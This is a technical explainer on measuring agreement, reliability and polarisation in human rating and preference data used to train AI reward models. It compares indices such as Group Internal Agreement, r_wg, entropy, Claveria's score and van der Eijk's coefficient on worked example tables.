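# Measuring Agreement Within and Between Groups in Preference and Rating Data

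## Ratings, preference labels and the meanings of agreement

Agreement statistics describe how closely people's answers match when they judge the same things. Content analysts, psychologists and medical researchers have long used them to check whether data based on human judgement can be trusted, and computational linguists adopted them in the 1990s. Developers of AI language models now need them too. They ask people to rate a model's responses or pick the better of two, then use the results to train the next model or decide which model is better. Whether those ratings and choices are dependable enough for these uses depends only partly on agreement, because "agreement" can refer to several properties of a dataset, and a dataset can have one without the others.

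### What the data look like

The raw material is a table. Each row belongs to an item: a statement, a model's response, or a pair of responses to the same prompt. Each column belongs to a rater, a person who judges (other authors write annotator, coder or labeller). Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with four raters, twelve items and answers from 1 to 5:

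| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | – | 3 | – | – |

Seven of the 48 cells are empty, which leaves 41 answers. Only rater B judged item 12, so Krippendorff leaves that answer out because there is no other to compare it with, and 40 remain. Likewise, a dataset with one rater per item has no information about agreement between raters, however many items it has. Gaps are common because human judgement is expensive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for instance, people scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and not every rater scored every pair.

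The cells can hold different kinds of answer. A Likert rating is an answer on an ordered scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". The format is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert and originates in his 1932 work (Lambert, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*). A preference label records which of two responses a rater judged better. Developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings of single responses as supplementary information, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback.

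In practice the two formats overlap. Developers can create preference labels from ratings by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Many interfaces also have raters compare two responses on a Likert scale. A five-point version runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The eight-point version in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Developers usually reduce these answers to A or B before training.

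That last step changes how much the raters seem to agree. On the eight-point scale, a rater who chooses 1 thinks A is far better and a rater who chooses 4 thinks it is barely better, but both get the same label. Raters who choose 4 and 5 are both close to indifferent, but they get opposite labels.

A preference label is also relative. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check the latest sources, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The preferred answer was also more accurate, but we cannot tell from the label alone whether the rater chose it for its accuracy, length or cautious tone. Lambert stresses that the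 chosen response need not be correct, since one must be chosen even when both are wrong.

### How labels train a reward model

Preference labels feed a reward model, which gives each response a score that should predict which response people prefer. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write *r*(*x*, A) for the score of response A to prompt *x*. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

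$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102. To build the reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' labels. They then train the language model itself to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

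The formula has no term for the rater, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. All ten might lean mildly towards A, each with a 70% chance of picking it, or seven might firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. The best-fitting score difference is about 0.85 in both cases, but in the second it describes none of the ten people. *PEBS* (2026) criticises reward models fitted to pooled judgements for this reason, because they match an average rater who need not exist.

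Collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that once raters differ, the formula is also a social-choice assumption, because it determines how much each person's preferences count without anyone having chosen those weights.

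One richer model multiplies the score difference by a separate number, β, for each rater. Raters with a β near zero pick almost at random, and those with a large positive β follow the scores closely. This allows for careless raters but still assumes a single ordering of the responses, so a person with different tastes can only be modeled as unreliable or, if β is negative, as consistently preferring the lower-scored response. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops the single ordering and gives each type of person a separate reward function.

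### Four properties in one small table

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies in health* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, although the two are distinct. This also happens outside medicine. For example, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), on measuring bias in language models, describes inter-rater reliability as the degree to which human raters agree.

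An invented example helps distinguish these meanings of agreement. Four raters judge four responses against the statement "This response is helpful" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Response | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States the wrong date for a treaty, with great assurance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Explains how to descale a kettle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
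| 3. Summarises a news article | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4. Tells someone who has just lost a job which offices to contact and by when, without a word of sympathy | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer to the same item. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that researchers count pairs because, with more than two raters, some can agree on an item while others disagree, so agreement on the item can't be recorded as a simple yes or no. Four raters form six pairs. All six pairs agree on responses 1 and 2, three agree on response 3, and two agree on response 4 (Ana with Ben, Chloe with Dev). That makes 17 pairs out of 24, or 71%.

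Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters' answers to the same items are interchangeable. It depends on whether the ratings distinguish between items. Pittelkow and colleagues define it as the share of all variation in the measurements that comes from differences between the things judged. For responses 1 to 3 alone, raw agreement is high, at 15 of 18 pairs, or 83%. But it would stay at 83% if those twelve ratings were shuffled at random among the three rows, because one row would always hold Dev's lone 5 and the other two would hold only 6s. Ana's ratings could replace Ben's, but so could a 6 for every response. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is exactly zero for these three rows.

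The opposite can happen too. A fifth rater, Eva, rates every response one point lower than Ben does, so their raw agreement is zero. But they put the responses in the same order, so any preference labels based on their ratings would all match.

Real data show a milder version of the gap. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, two raters' scores were within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons when they judged similarity of meaning, and in 78.1% when they judged overall similarity. Yet the ratings of meaning were less reliable, with an alpha of 0.329 compared with 0.373 for overall similarity.

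Ratings are polarised when their distribution has two or more separate clusters. The ratings of Response 4 have this shape, with two at 2 and two at 6. Their mean is 4, a rating nobody gave. Ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have the same mean and lie further apart on average, but they would not form clusters. Four ratings are far too few to establish that a wider population has split in two.

Validity is whether the answers measure what they are meant to measure, and agreement alone cannot establish it. All four raters found response 1 helpful, even though its date is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this problem in preference data, where a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is false. Artstein and Poesio make the general point that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement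 measures for language research, warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also create artificial agreement, and that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which may match for the wrong reasons.

Disagreement does not show that anyone was careless. The row "2, 2, 6, 6" could arise in several other ways. Ana and Ben may take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, while Chloe and Dev take it to mean informative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses these two readings and adds a third, "actionable". The split would remain even if each rater applied one reading carefully and gave the same rating again a month later. The fault would then be in the question, and the remedy would be to say what "helpful" means. If all four understood the word alike but wanted different things from a reply to bad news, no rewording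 would bring them together, and a developer would have to decide whose wishes the model should serve. Some raters may also have no opinion and answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. This old argument for demanding high agreement is persuasive where each item has a right answer, such as the date of a treaty. It is much weaker for response 4, where careful people may differ without any of them being wrong. Preference datasets mix both kinds of item, often under the same instruction to choose the better response.

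### Five groups of fourteen raters

The disputes over how to score agreement are easier to follow with fixed examples. In each of the five groups below, fourteen raters judge one statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Each cell shows how many raters chose that point.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
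| H2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| H4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| H5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

H1 agrees most, since everyone in it gave the same answer. The mean doesn't help rank the rest. It is exactly 4 in H2, H3 and H4, even though their ratings are distributed very differently, and it is slightly higher in H5 than in H1 (6.14 against 6), even though H5 has two dissenters.

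It is less clear which group ranks second. In H5, twelve of the fourteen raters gave the same answer, but the other two gave answers as far from it as the scale allows. In H4, no two ratings differ by more than two points, but the raters split evenly over whether the statement is true. H5 ranks second if agreement is judged by which side raters take, and H4 does if it is judged by the largest difference between any two ratings.

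It is no easier to say which group agrees least. If agreement means giving exactly the same answer, the polarised group, H3, agrees more than the scattered group, H2, because each rater in H3 matches six others while each rater in H2 matches only one. Yet H3 also looks like the worst possible outcome, since half its raters are at each extreme.

Changing the response format can also erase differences between groups. If 1 meant "A much better" and 7 meant "B much better", and developers kept only the direction of each answer, H3 and H4 would both become seven labels for A and seven for B. A reward model would then get the same training data whether the fourteen people had strong, opposing preferences or only slight ones.

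## Agreement within one group on one question

Reducing each rating to the side it falls on gives a simple way to score how divided a group is, but it discards detail. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used such a score, called Group Internal Agreement, while testing whether a language model could write statements that people with differing political views would accept.

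### How Group Internal Agreement works

The DeepMind researchers recruited people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Each group considered a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Participants first used a seven-point Likert scale to rate a position statement, which restates the question as a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). They then wrote their opinions. A language model with 70 billion parameters used those opinions to draft sixteen consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft. Participants then used the same scale to rate the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

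Group Internal Agreement summarises the ratings of the position statement, so it records how divided the group was before anyone saw a draft. To compute it, drop every rating of 4 and let *p* be the share of the remaining ratings that are above 4. Then

$$G = 2\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right|.$$

Suppose five people answer 6, 5, 7, 5 and 2. Four of the five ratings are above 4, so *p* is 0.8 and *G* is 0.6. *G* also equals the majority's lead (four minus one, or three) divided by the number of people who took a side (five).

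The formula in the paper's appendix is missing absolute value bars. As written, it gives −1 when everyone agrees with the statement and +1 when everyone disagrees, but the accompanying text gives a score of 1 in both cases because the group is unanimous.

Bakker and colleagues call a question divisive for a group if the score is below 1, meaning at least one person dissented. By this standard, 50.6% of the questions that groups discussed were divisive when the topics resembled those in the model's training data, and 37.1% were when the topics were new to the model. On the divisive questions, 65.6% of the trained model's drafts were less divisive than the position statement. For 40.8% of the divisive questions, at least one of the model's drafts had every group member's support.

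Those two results need a baseline because, if we select cases where people disagreed about one statement, they will probably disagree less about many other statements, whoever wrote them. The same language model with written instructions but no further training is a suitable baseline, since it was tested on the same divisive questions. With that model, 54.6% of drafts were less divisive and 33.8% of questions had unanimous support. Training therefore raised these shares by eleven and seven percentage points, a much smaller effect than we would infer from the original two results alone.

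The 65.6% is also hard to interpret exactly, because the appendix does not explain how the researchers compared two measures that are on different scales. For drafts, they used the share of people who agreed, so that a draft everyone rejected would not count as a success. A 3–2 majority is 0.6 on that measure but 0.2 on Group Internal Agreement. The figure for unanimous support does not have this problem.

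Everyone in a group might also agree with a draft because it is well written or bland. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members rated their agreement with the drafts 0.47 points lower than members whose opinions were included, but rated the writing quality about the same. So some of the agreement depended on the model having people's actual views.

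### Where the score misleads

Group Internal Agreement does not depend on how strongly people hold their views. Ratings of 3, 3, 5, 5 and 4 give a score of 0, and so do ratings of 1, 1, 7, 7 and 4, although the first group is nearly indifferent and the second is strongly divided. However, a one-point difference near the middle of the scale can change the score a lot. A group that answers 4, 7, 7, 7 and 7 scores 1, but if the first person answers 3 instead, the score falls to 0.6 and the question becomes divisive. The score would still be 0.6 if that person answered 1.

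Dropping the neutral ratings can also leave too few answers to measure agreement. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 7 give a perfect score of 1 based on one person's answer. If all five people answer 4, the score is undefined because no ratings remain, even though their answers are identical. Such cases were rare in this study, where only about 5% of ratings of position statements were neutral, but they could be common for a question on which many people have no view. Anyone reporting the score should therefore also report how many ratings remain after the 4s are dropped.

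Group size limits the possible scores. With no neutral ratings, five raters can score only 1, 0.6 or 0.2, for splits of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Four raters can score only 1, 0.5 or 0. Small groups' scores also overstate agreement in the population they come from. If the public were split exactly in half, random groups of four or five people who all took a side would still average 0.375, and groups of fourteen would average about 0.21.

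The share of divisive questions also depends on group size, since a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. Comparing the two published shares is therefore risky, because the study's main comparison used groups of five for the familiar topics and groups of four for the new ones. If we remove one person at random from a group of five, a 4–1 split becomes unanimous one time in five, and a 3–2 split never does. Cutting every familiar-topic group from five to four would lower the 50.6% share by at most a fifth, to 40.5%, ignoring neutral ratings. Group size could therefore explain up to ten of the 13.5 points between the two shares, and chance or the choice of topics could explain the rest.

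Even this estimate assumes that the shares come only from the main comparison. Bakker and colleagues also compared the model's drafts with opinions written by people, and used groups of four there for both sets of topics. The appendix does not state whether the published shares include those groups, or whether the researchers first removed participants whose repeated ratings were inconsistent.

### Measuring the distance between ratings

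In an example from the same study, the choice of measure determines which of two drafts appears to have more agreement. Four participants considered whether to ban smoking in the home. They rated one draft, which opposed a ban, 5, 7, 3 and 7, and another, which supported a ban if children were present, 4, 6, 2 and 4. Group Internal Agreement is 0.5 for the first draft and 0 for the second, but the second draft's ratings are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.63 compared with 1.91 for the first.

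The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean. For *n* raters, we add up the squared distances from the mean, divide by *n* − 1 and take the square root. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes it as a direct index of agreement but notes that it tends to grow with the number of points on the scale, so we can't use it to compare agreement on a five-point question with agreement on a seven-point one.

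The standard deviation squares each rating's distance from the mean, which gives distant ratings a lot of weight. It is 2.18 for H5, the group with twelve 7s and two 1s, and 2.08 for H2, whose ratings are spread evenly over the whole scale. So H5 appears to agree slightly less than a group with no common view. The average deviation, which uses plain distances instead of squared ones, reverses that order, with 1.47 for H5 and 1.71 for H2. Measuring distances from the median instead of the mean, which O'Neill mentions as a way to limit the effect of outliers, lowers H5's average deviation to 0.86, below the 1.00 of H4, where everyone answered 3 or 5.

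None of these figures tells us how much spread to expect from people who answer at random. The index r_wg includes that comparison. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, a report that became a journal article in 1984, extended a formula published by Finn in 1970. They wanted an index for cases in which one group judges one thing, such as reviewers assessing a single manuscript. Since all the raters are judging the same thing, James and colleagues attribute the variance of their ratings, *s*², to error. They then divide it by the variance that purely random answers would have:

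$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}.$$

Here *A* is the number of points on the scale, and the formula for σ² assumes that random answers fall on each point equally often. On a seven-point scale, σ² is 4. In one of their examples, ten raters give three 6s and seven 7s. The variance is 0.23, so r_wg is 1 − 0.23/4, or 0.94. An r_wg of 0 means the ratings varied as much as random answers would.

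James and colleagues called this index a form of interrater reliability. The term does not fit well, because ratings of a single item cannot show whether the raters distinguish between items. Schmidt and Hunter criticised the index in 1989, and Demaree, Wolf and James (1993) responded in *rwg* with a new derivation that presents it as a measure of agreement.

### The dispute over the random baseline

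The main objection to r_wg concerns σ². People who have no real opinion or are not paying attention rarely spread their answers evenly over a scale. They may pick the middle to be safe or the top to be polite. If everyone does this, their ratings will cluster regardless of what they think, and comparing them with evenly spread answers will make the clustering look like agreement.

James and colleagues saw this problem and suggested replacing the even spread with one that reflects the expected bias. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In one of their examples, ten raters give five 4s and five 5s on a five-point scale. r_wg is 0.86 with an even baseline, 0.79 if we assume that raters with no real opinion would lean slightly towards the top of the scale out of politeness, and 0.36 if we assume they would lean strongly towards it.

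Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which baseline is right. A cluster of high ratings for a manager may mean that the manager is good or that the raters are lenient. James and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for outside evidence of bias, choose a few plausible baselines and report the range of agreement values that result.

Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014) report in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg* that researchers have mostly used the even spread. They argue that this baseline is reasonable only if raters have no biases, if their biases cancel out, or if they behave like random number generators. They also point to a conflict of interest, since the researchers who choose the baseline often want to show that their raters agree. I find no good solution to this in the formula itself, so a value of r_wg is incomplete unless the baseline is reported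 with it.

For H4, the usual baseline gives an r_wg of 0.73. If we assume instead that undecided raters drift towards the middle of the scale, we can use James and colleagues' triangular baseline, which has a variance of 2.5 on seven points, and r_wg falls to 0.57. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable agreement, so H4 passes only with the usual baseline. O'Neill traces that threshold to little more than a phone call in 1987. It is also odd that H4 can pass at all, since its members split evenly over whether the statement is true.

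The index is negative when ratings vary more than random answers would. It is −1.42 for H3, where the group split 7–7 between the extremes, and −0.19 for H5, where it split 12–2. James and colleagues recommend replacing negative values with 0, which would give both items the same score. O'Neill objects that this discards information, because strongly negative values indicate clusters at the ends of the scale. A variant by Lindell and colleagues avoids most negative values by dividing by the largest possible variance, 9 on a seven-point scale, so a group split evenly between the extremes scores about 0.

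Another variant, Brown and Hauenstein's a_wg, adjusts for the mean. When a group's mean is close to the end of the scale, its ratings can't vary much, and r_wg tends to be high for that reason alone. Brown and Hauenstein therefore compare the variance with the largest one possible for that mean. This gives a strange result for H5, whose twelve 7s and two 1s have a mean of 6.14. No fourteen ratings with that mean could vary more, so H5's a_wg is −1, the worst possible score and the same as H3's, even though six in seven of H5's members gave the same answer.

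### Counting identical answers

Other measures depend only on how many people chose each answer. One is the plurality share, the proportion who gave the most common answer. It is 0.86 for H5. For H3 and H4 it is 0.5, because it is the same whether the two camps answered 1 and 7 or 3 and 5.

The plurality share also does not depend on how the remaining answers are distributed. Suppose that four of eight raters choose 6. The share is 0.5 whether the other four all choose 7 or each choose a different point. Entropy separates these cases. If *p*ᵢ is the share of raters who chose point *i*, entropy is

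$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where points that nobody chose add nothing. It measures, in bits, how uncertain we would be about the answer of a rater picked at random. It is 1 bit if the other four raters all choose 7, and 2 bits if they scatter. Unanimity gives 0, and an even spread over seven points gives the maximum of 2.81.

High entropy means low agreement, so it can be convenient to reverse the scale. Negentropy is the maximum entropy minus the observed entropy, and dividing it by the maximum gives a score from 0 to 1. H5 scores 0.79, and H3 and H4 both score 0.64. Small groups distort this score as well. Five raters can use at most five of the seven points, so they score at least 0.17 even if no two agree.

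Claveria (2018), in *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales*, offers a geometric alternative. Imagine a shape with one corner for each possible answer. A unanimous group sits at a corner, an evenly spread group sits at the centre, and every other group lies somewhere in between. Claveria's score is the group's distance from the centre divided by the distance from the centre to a corner:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i^2 - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}},$$

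where *N* is the number of possible answers. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are the same. The score is therefore close to a rescaled version of raw agreement. Neutral answers count like any others, so a group that unanimously answers 4 scores 1, whereas its Group Internal Agreement is undefined.

Claveria applied the measure to surveys in which consumers in eight European countries said whether they expected unemployment to rise or fall. Adding the measure to a standard forecasting model significantly reduced errors in five of the countries, which is evidence that consensus among consumers carries information about the economy. Claveria did not test the other formulas, so the result does not show that this one measures consensus better.

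### Combining counts and distances

Tastle and Wierman, in *An objective measure of consensus*, start from entropy and add the distance between answers. Their score is

$$\text{consensus} = 1 + \sum_i p_i \log_2\left(1 - \frac{|x_i - \mu|}{d}\right),$$

where *x*ᵢ is a point on the scale, μ is the mean rating and *d* is the distance between the ends of the scale, which is 6 here. For each answer, take its distance from the mean as a fraction of *d*, subtract that from 1 and take the logarithm. Answers at the mean contribute 0, and answers further away lower the score.

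In H3 every rating is 3 points from the mean of 4, so the fraction is one half, its logarithm is −1 and the score is 0. In H4 every rating is 1 point from the mean, and the score is 0.74. The measure thus distinguishes the two groups, which have the same plurality share and entropy. A group spread evenly over the seven points scores between them, at 0.47, though the documentation of Stan, a statistical software project, gives 0.5 for an even spread.

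H5 scores 0.41, which again puts it below the evenly spread group. The logarithm falls steeply as distances approach the full length of the scale, so the two people who answered 1 lower the score a lot. *Extending the Consensus Measure* (Tastle and Tastle, 2006) adapts the formula to compare ratings with a chosen point instead of the mean. If that point is "strongly agree", the result, unlike the original score, can distinguish a group united in favour of a statement from one united against it.

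### The five groups compared

In the table, higher values mean more agreement, except for the standard deviation and entropy, where lower values do. The r_wg values use the even baseline, with negative results left as they are.

| Measure | What it measures | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Internal Agreement | The majority's lead among those who took a side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
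| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean, in scale points | 0 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 1.04 | 2.18 |
| r_wg | How much less ratings vary than random answers | 1 | −0.08 | −1.42 | 0.73 | −0.19 |
| Plurality share | How many gave the most common answer | 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Entropy (bits) | How hard it is to guess a rater's answer | 0 | 2.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Claveria's score | How far the group is from an even spread | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
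| Tastle and Wierman's consensus | How close ratings are to the mean, with a steep penalty for distant ones | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

H2's ratings are spread perfectly evenly across the scale, but its r_wg is slightly below 0 rather than exactly 0 because *s*² divides by *n* − 1 and σ² is not adjusted for sample size. The discrepancy is larger in smaller groups.

All seven measures rank H1 first, but they differ on second place. H5 is second on Group Internal Agreement, plurality share, entropy and Claveria's score, while H4 is second on the three measures based on distance. Plurality share, entropy and Claveria's score rank the scattered group, H2, last, while the distance measures rank the polarised group, H3, last. Group Internal Agreement gives H2, H3 and H4 the same score.

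The right measure depends on what the ratings are for. Group Internal Agreement is enough to show how evenly a group splits into two sides, provided that few people are neutral. It gives the same score to a 12–2 split in favour and a 12–2 split against, so a developer who wants to know whether a statement has majority support needs *p*, the share who agree. To check whether a mean rating fairly represents the group, a developer needs a measure of distance, and the standard deviation has the advantage of requiring no assumption about random answers. When the scale points are categories with no meaningful distance between them, entropy or the plurality share is more suitable. For a single item with fourteen ratings, printing the seven counts is often simplest.

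Most of this disagreement between measures disappears if developers keep only A-or-B preference labels. With two possible answers, every measure in the table depends only on the size of the majority, so for a fixed number of raters they rank items in the same order. Their values still differ widely. When seven of ten raters prefer A, the plurality share is 0.7, Group Internal Agreement and Claveria's score are both 0.4, Tastle and Wierman's consensus is 0.12, and r_wg is 0.07.

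## Scoring polarised ratings

A measure of spread can't show whether a group has split into camps. H5 and H2, for example, have almost the same standard deviation, although H5 has one large camp and one small, distant one and H2 has no camps. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the group without camps has the larger spread. Six people with evenly spaced opinions of −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 have a total squared deviation of 2.8, compared with 1.5 for six people split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

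A polarisation score could depend on how many clusters there are, how far apart they are, how equal they are in size and how tightly grouped the ratings are within each one. Specialists disagree about which of these matter. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, asked polarisation researchers what they look for in a set of opinions. Of the 44 whose answers they could classify, 77% mentioned clustering, 43% mentioned opinions at the extremes, 39% mentioned distance and 16% mentioned balance between the clusters. Existing scores also differ in which of these features they take into account.

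### Van der Eijk's layers

Cees van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement, *A*, published in 2001, is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers spread evenly over the scale and −1 when the group splits evenly between the two ends. To compute it, we cut the histogram of ratings into horizontal layers. For the first layer, we find the least popular of the points that anyone chose and take that many ratings from every occupied point. We repeat this with the remaining ratings until none are left. Every occupied point in a layer has the same number of ratings, so the layer's agreement depends only on which points are occupied.

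For each layer, go through every set of three scale points in order. A trio counts against a single peak if its outer points are occupied and its middle point is empty. It counts in favour if the middle point and one outer point are occupied and the other outer point is empty. All other trios are ignored. With *T*₊ trios in favour, *T*₋ against, *K* points on the scale and *S* of them occupied, the layer's score is

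$$A_{\text{layer}} = U\left(1 - \frac{S-1}{K-1}\right), \qquad U = \frac{(K-2)\,T_{+} - (K-1)\,T_{-}}{(K-2)(T_{+} + T_{-})}.$$

By convention, *U* is 1 when no trio counts either way. The overall *A* is the average of the layer scores, weighted by each layer's share of the ratings.

H1 has one occupied point and scores 1. H2 has seven, so the bracket and the score are both zero. In H3, the points 1 and 7 form five trios with the empty points between them, and all five count against a single peak, so *U* is −1.2 and *A* is −1. In H4, the points 3 and 5 form one trio that counts against a single peak (with 4) and four that count in favour (with 1, 2, 6 and 7), so *U* is 0.56 and *A* is 0.47. H5 needs two layers. The first takes two ratings from each end and scores −1, and the second holds the ten remaining 7s and scores 1. The average of these scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each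 layer (four and ten), is 0.43.

H4 and H5 therefore get almost the same score, H4 because its camps are close together and H5 because one of its camps is small. The coefficient is very sensitive to the distance between camps. If H4's raters had answered 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 5, *A* would have dropped from 0.47 to −0.27. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in artificial data, where a histogram with two visible peaks counted as unpolarised under *A* until they moved the peaks further apart. The formula gives its most polarised value only for an even split between the two ends of the scale, although Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima write that it does so for any even split between two points that are not neighbours.

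Strongly negative values seem to be rare in practice. *What polarizes citizens?* applied the coefficient to 817 statements on political issues that a German online panel had rated. About 20% had a negative score, and the lowest was −0.55. The panel was not a random sample, so these figures may not hold for the German public.

### Esteban and Ray's exponent

The economists Joan-Maria Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed their index in 1994 to describe the distribution of income. They start from the antagonism that one person feels towards another, which they assume grows with the distance between the two and with the size of the first person's own group, because people in larger groups identify with them more strongly. Adding this up over all pairs gives

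$$ER_\alpha = c \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{\,1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |x_i - x_j|,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people at point *x*ᵢ and *c* is a scaling constant. Here *c* is chosen so that H3 scores 1.

The exponent α sets how much group size matters, and Esteban and Ray allow values above 0 and up to about 1.6. At 0, the index is proportional to the average distance between two raters picked at random, which is a measure of spread, and H2 scores 0.76 while H5 scores 0.49. Raising α lowers H2's score because each of its seven groups contains only two people. At 0.8, H2 scores 0.28 and H5 scores 0.47. At 1.6, H2 scores 0.10 and H5 scores 0.61. H4 scores 0.33 throughout because its camps are the same size as H3's and a third as far apart. H2, the scattered group, is therefore either the second most polarised of the five or the least polarised after the unanimous one, depending on the analyst's choice of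 α.

Esteban and Ray justify the index with three requirements. Polarisation should rise when a middle group moves towards a smaller group that is already nearer to it than the largest group is. It should also rise when people leave the centre for the two ends in equal numbers. The third requirement, which separates polarisation from spread, concerns one large group and two small groups that are close together and some way from it. If the small groups merge at the point halfway between them, variance falls but polarisation should rise, because the large group now faces a united opponent.

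The index treats people at neighbouring scale points as belonging to different groups, so its weight on group size can lower the score sharply when a camp spreads across adjacent points. Suppose three of the seven raters at each end of H3 move one point inwards, so that the counts are 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4. H3 still has two distant camps, but with α at 0.8 its score falls from 1 to 0.55. Some fall is reasonable because the camps are less tight, but a finer response scale could spread the ratings in the same way without any change in what people think.

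### Looking for separate peaks

Two other scores ignore distance and look only at the shape of the histogram. The bimodality coefficient combines the skewness of the ratings, γ, which measures how lopsided they are, with their kurtosis, κ, which is low when ratings pile up in two places and high when a few lie far from the rest:

$$BC = \frac{\gamma^2 + 1}{\kappa}.$$

Analysts usually compare the result with about 0.55, the value for a uniform distribution, and treat anything higher as a sign of two or more peaks. In Musco and colleagues' example, the two groups score 1 and the evenly spaced opinions score 0.58, even though the evenly spaced opinions have the greater spread.

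The coefficient gives false positives on skewed ratings, because skewness raises it whether or not there is a second peak. Di Martino and colleagues tested it on artificial data that fell steadily from a single peak at one end, and its value indicated strong bimodality. Ratings of model responses can easily have this shape. For example, if eight raters answer 7, three answer 6, and one each answers 5, 4 and 3, the coefficient is 0.79.

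The coefficient also fails when raters use only two points of the scale. It is then always exactly 1, so it can't distinguish H3, H4 and H5 from one another, or from a group in which thirteen people answer 7 and one answers 6. A version corrected for small samples does worse here, because it scores H5, a 12–2 split, as more polarised (0.82) than H3, an even split (0.68).

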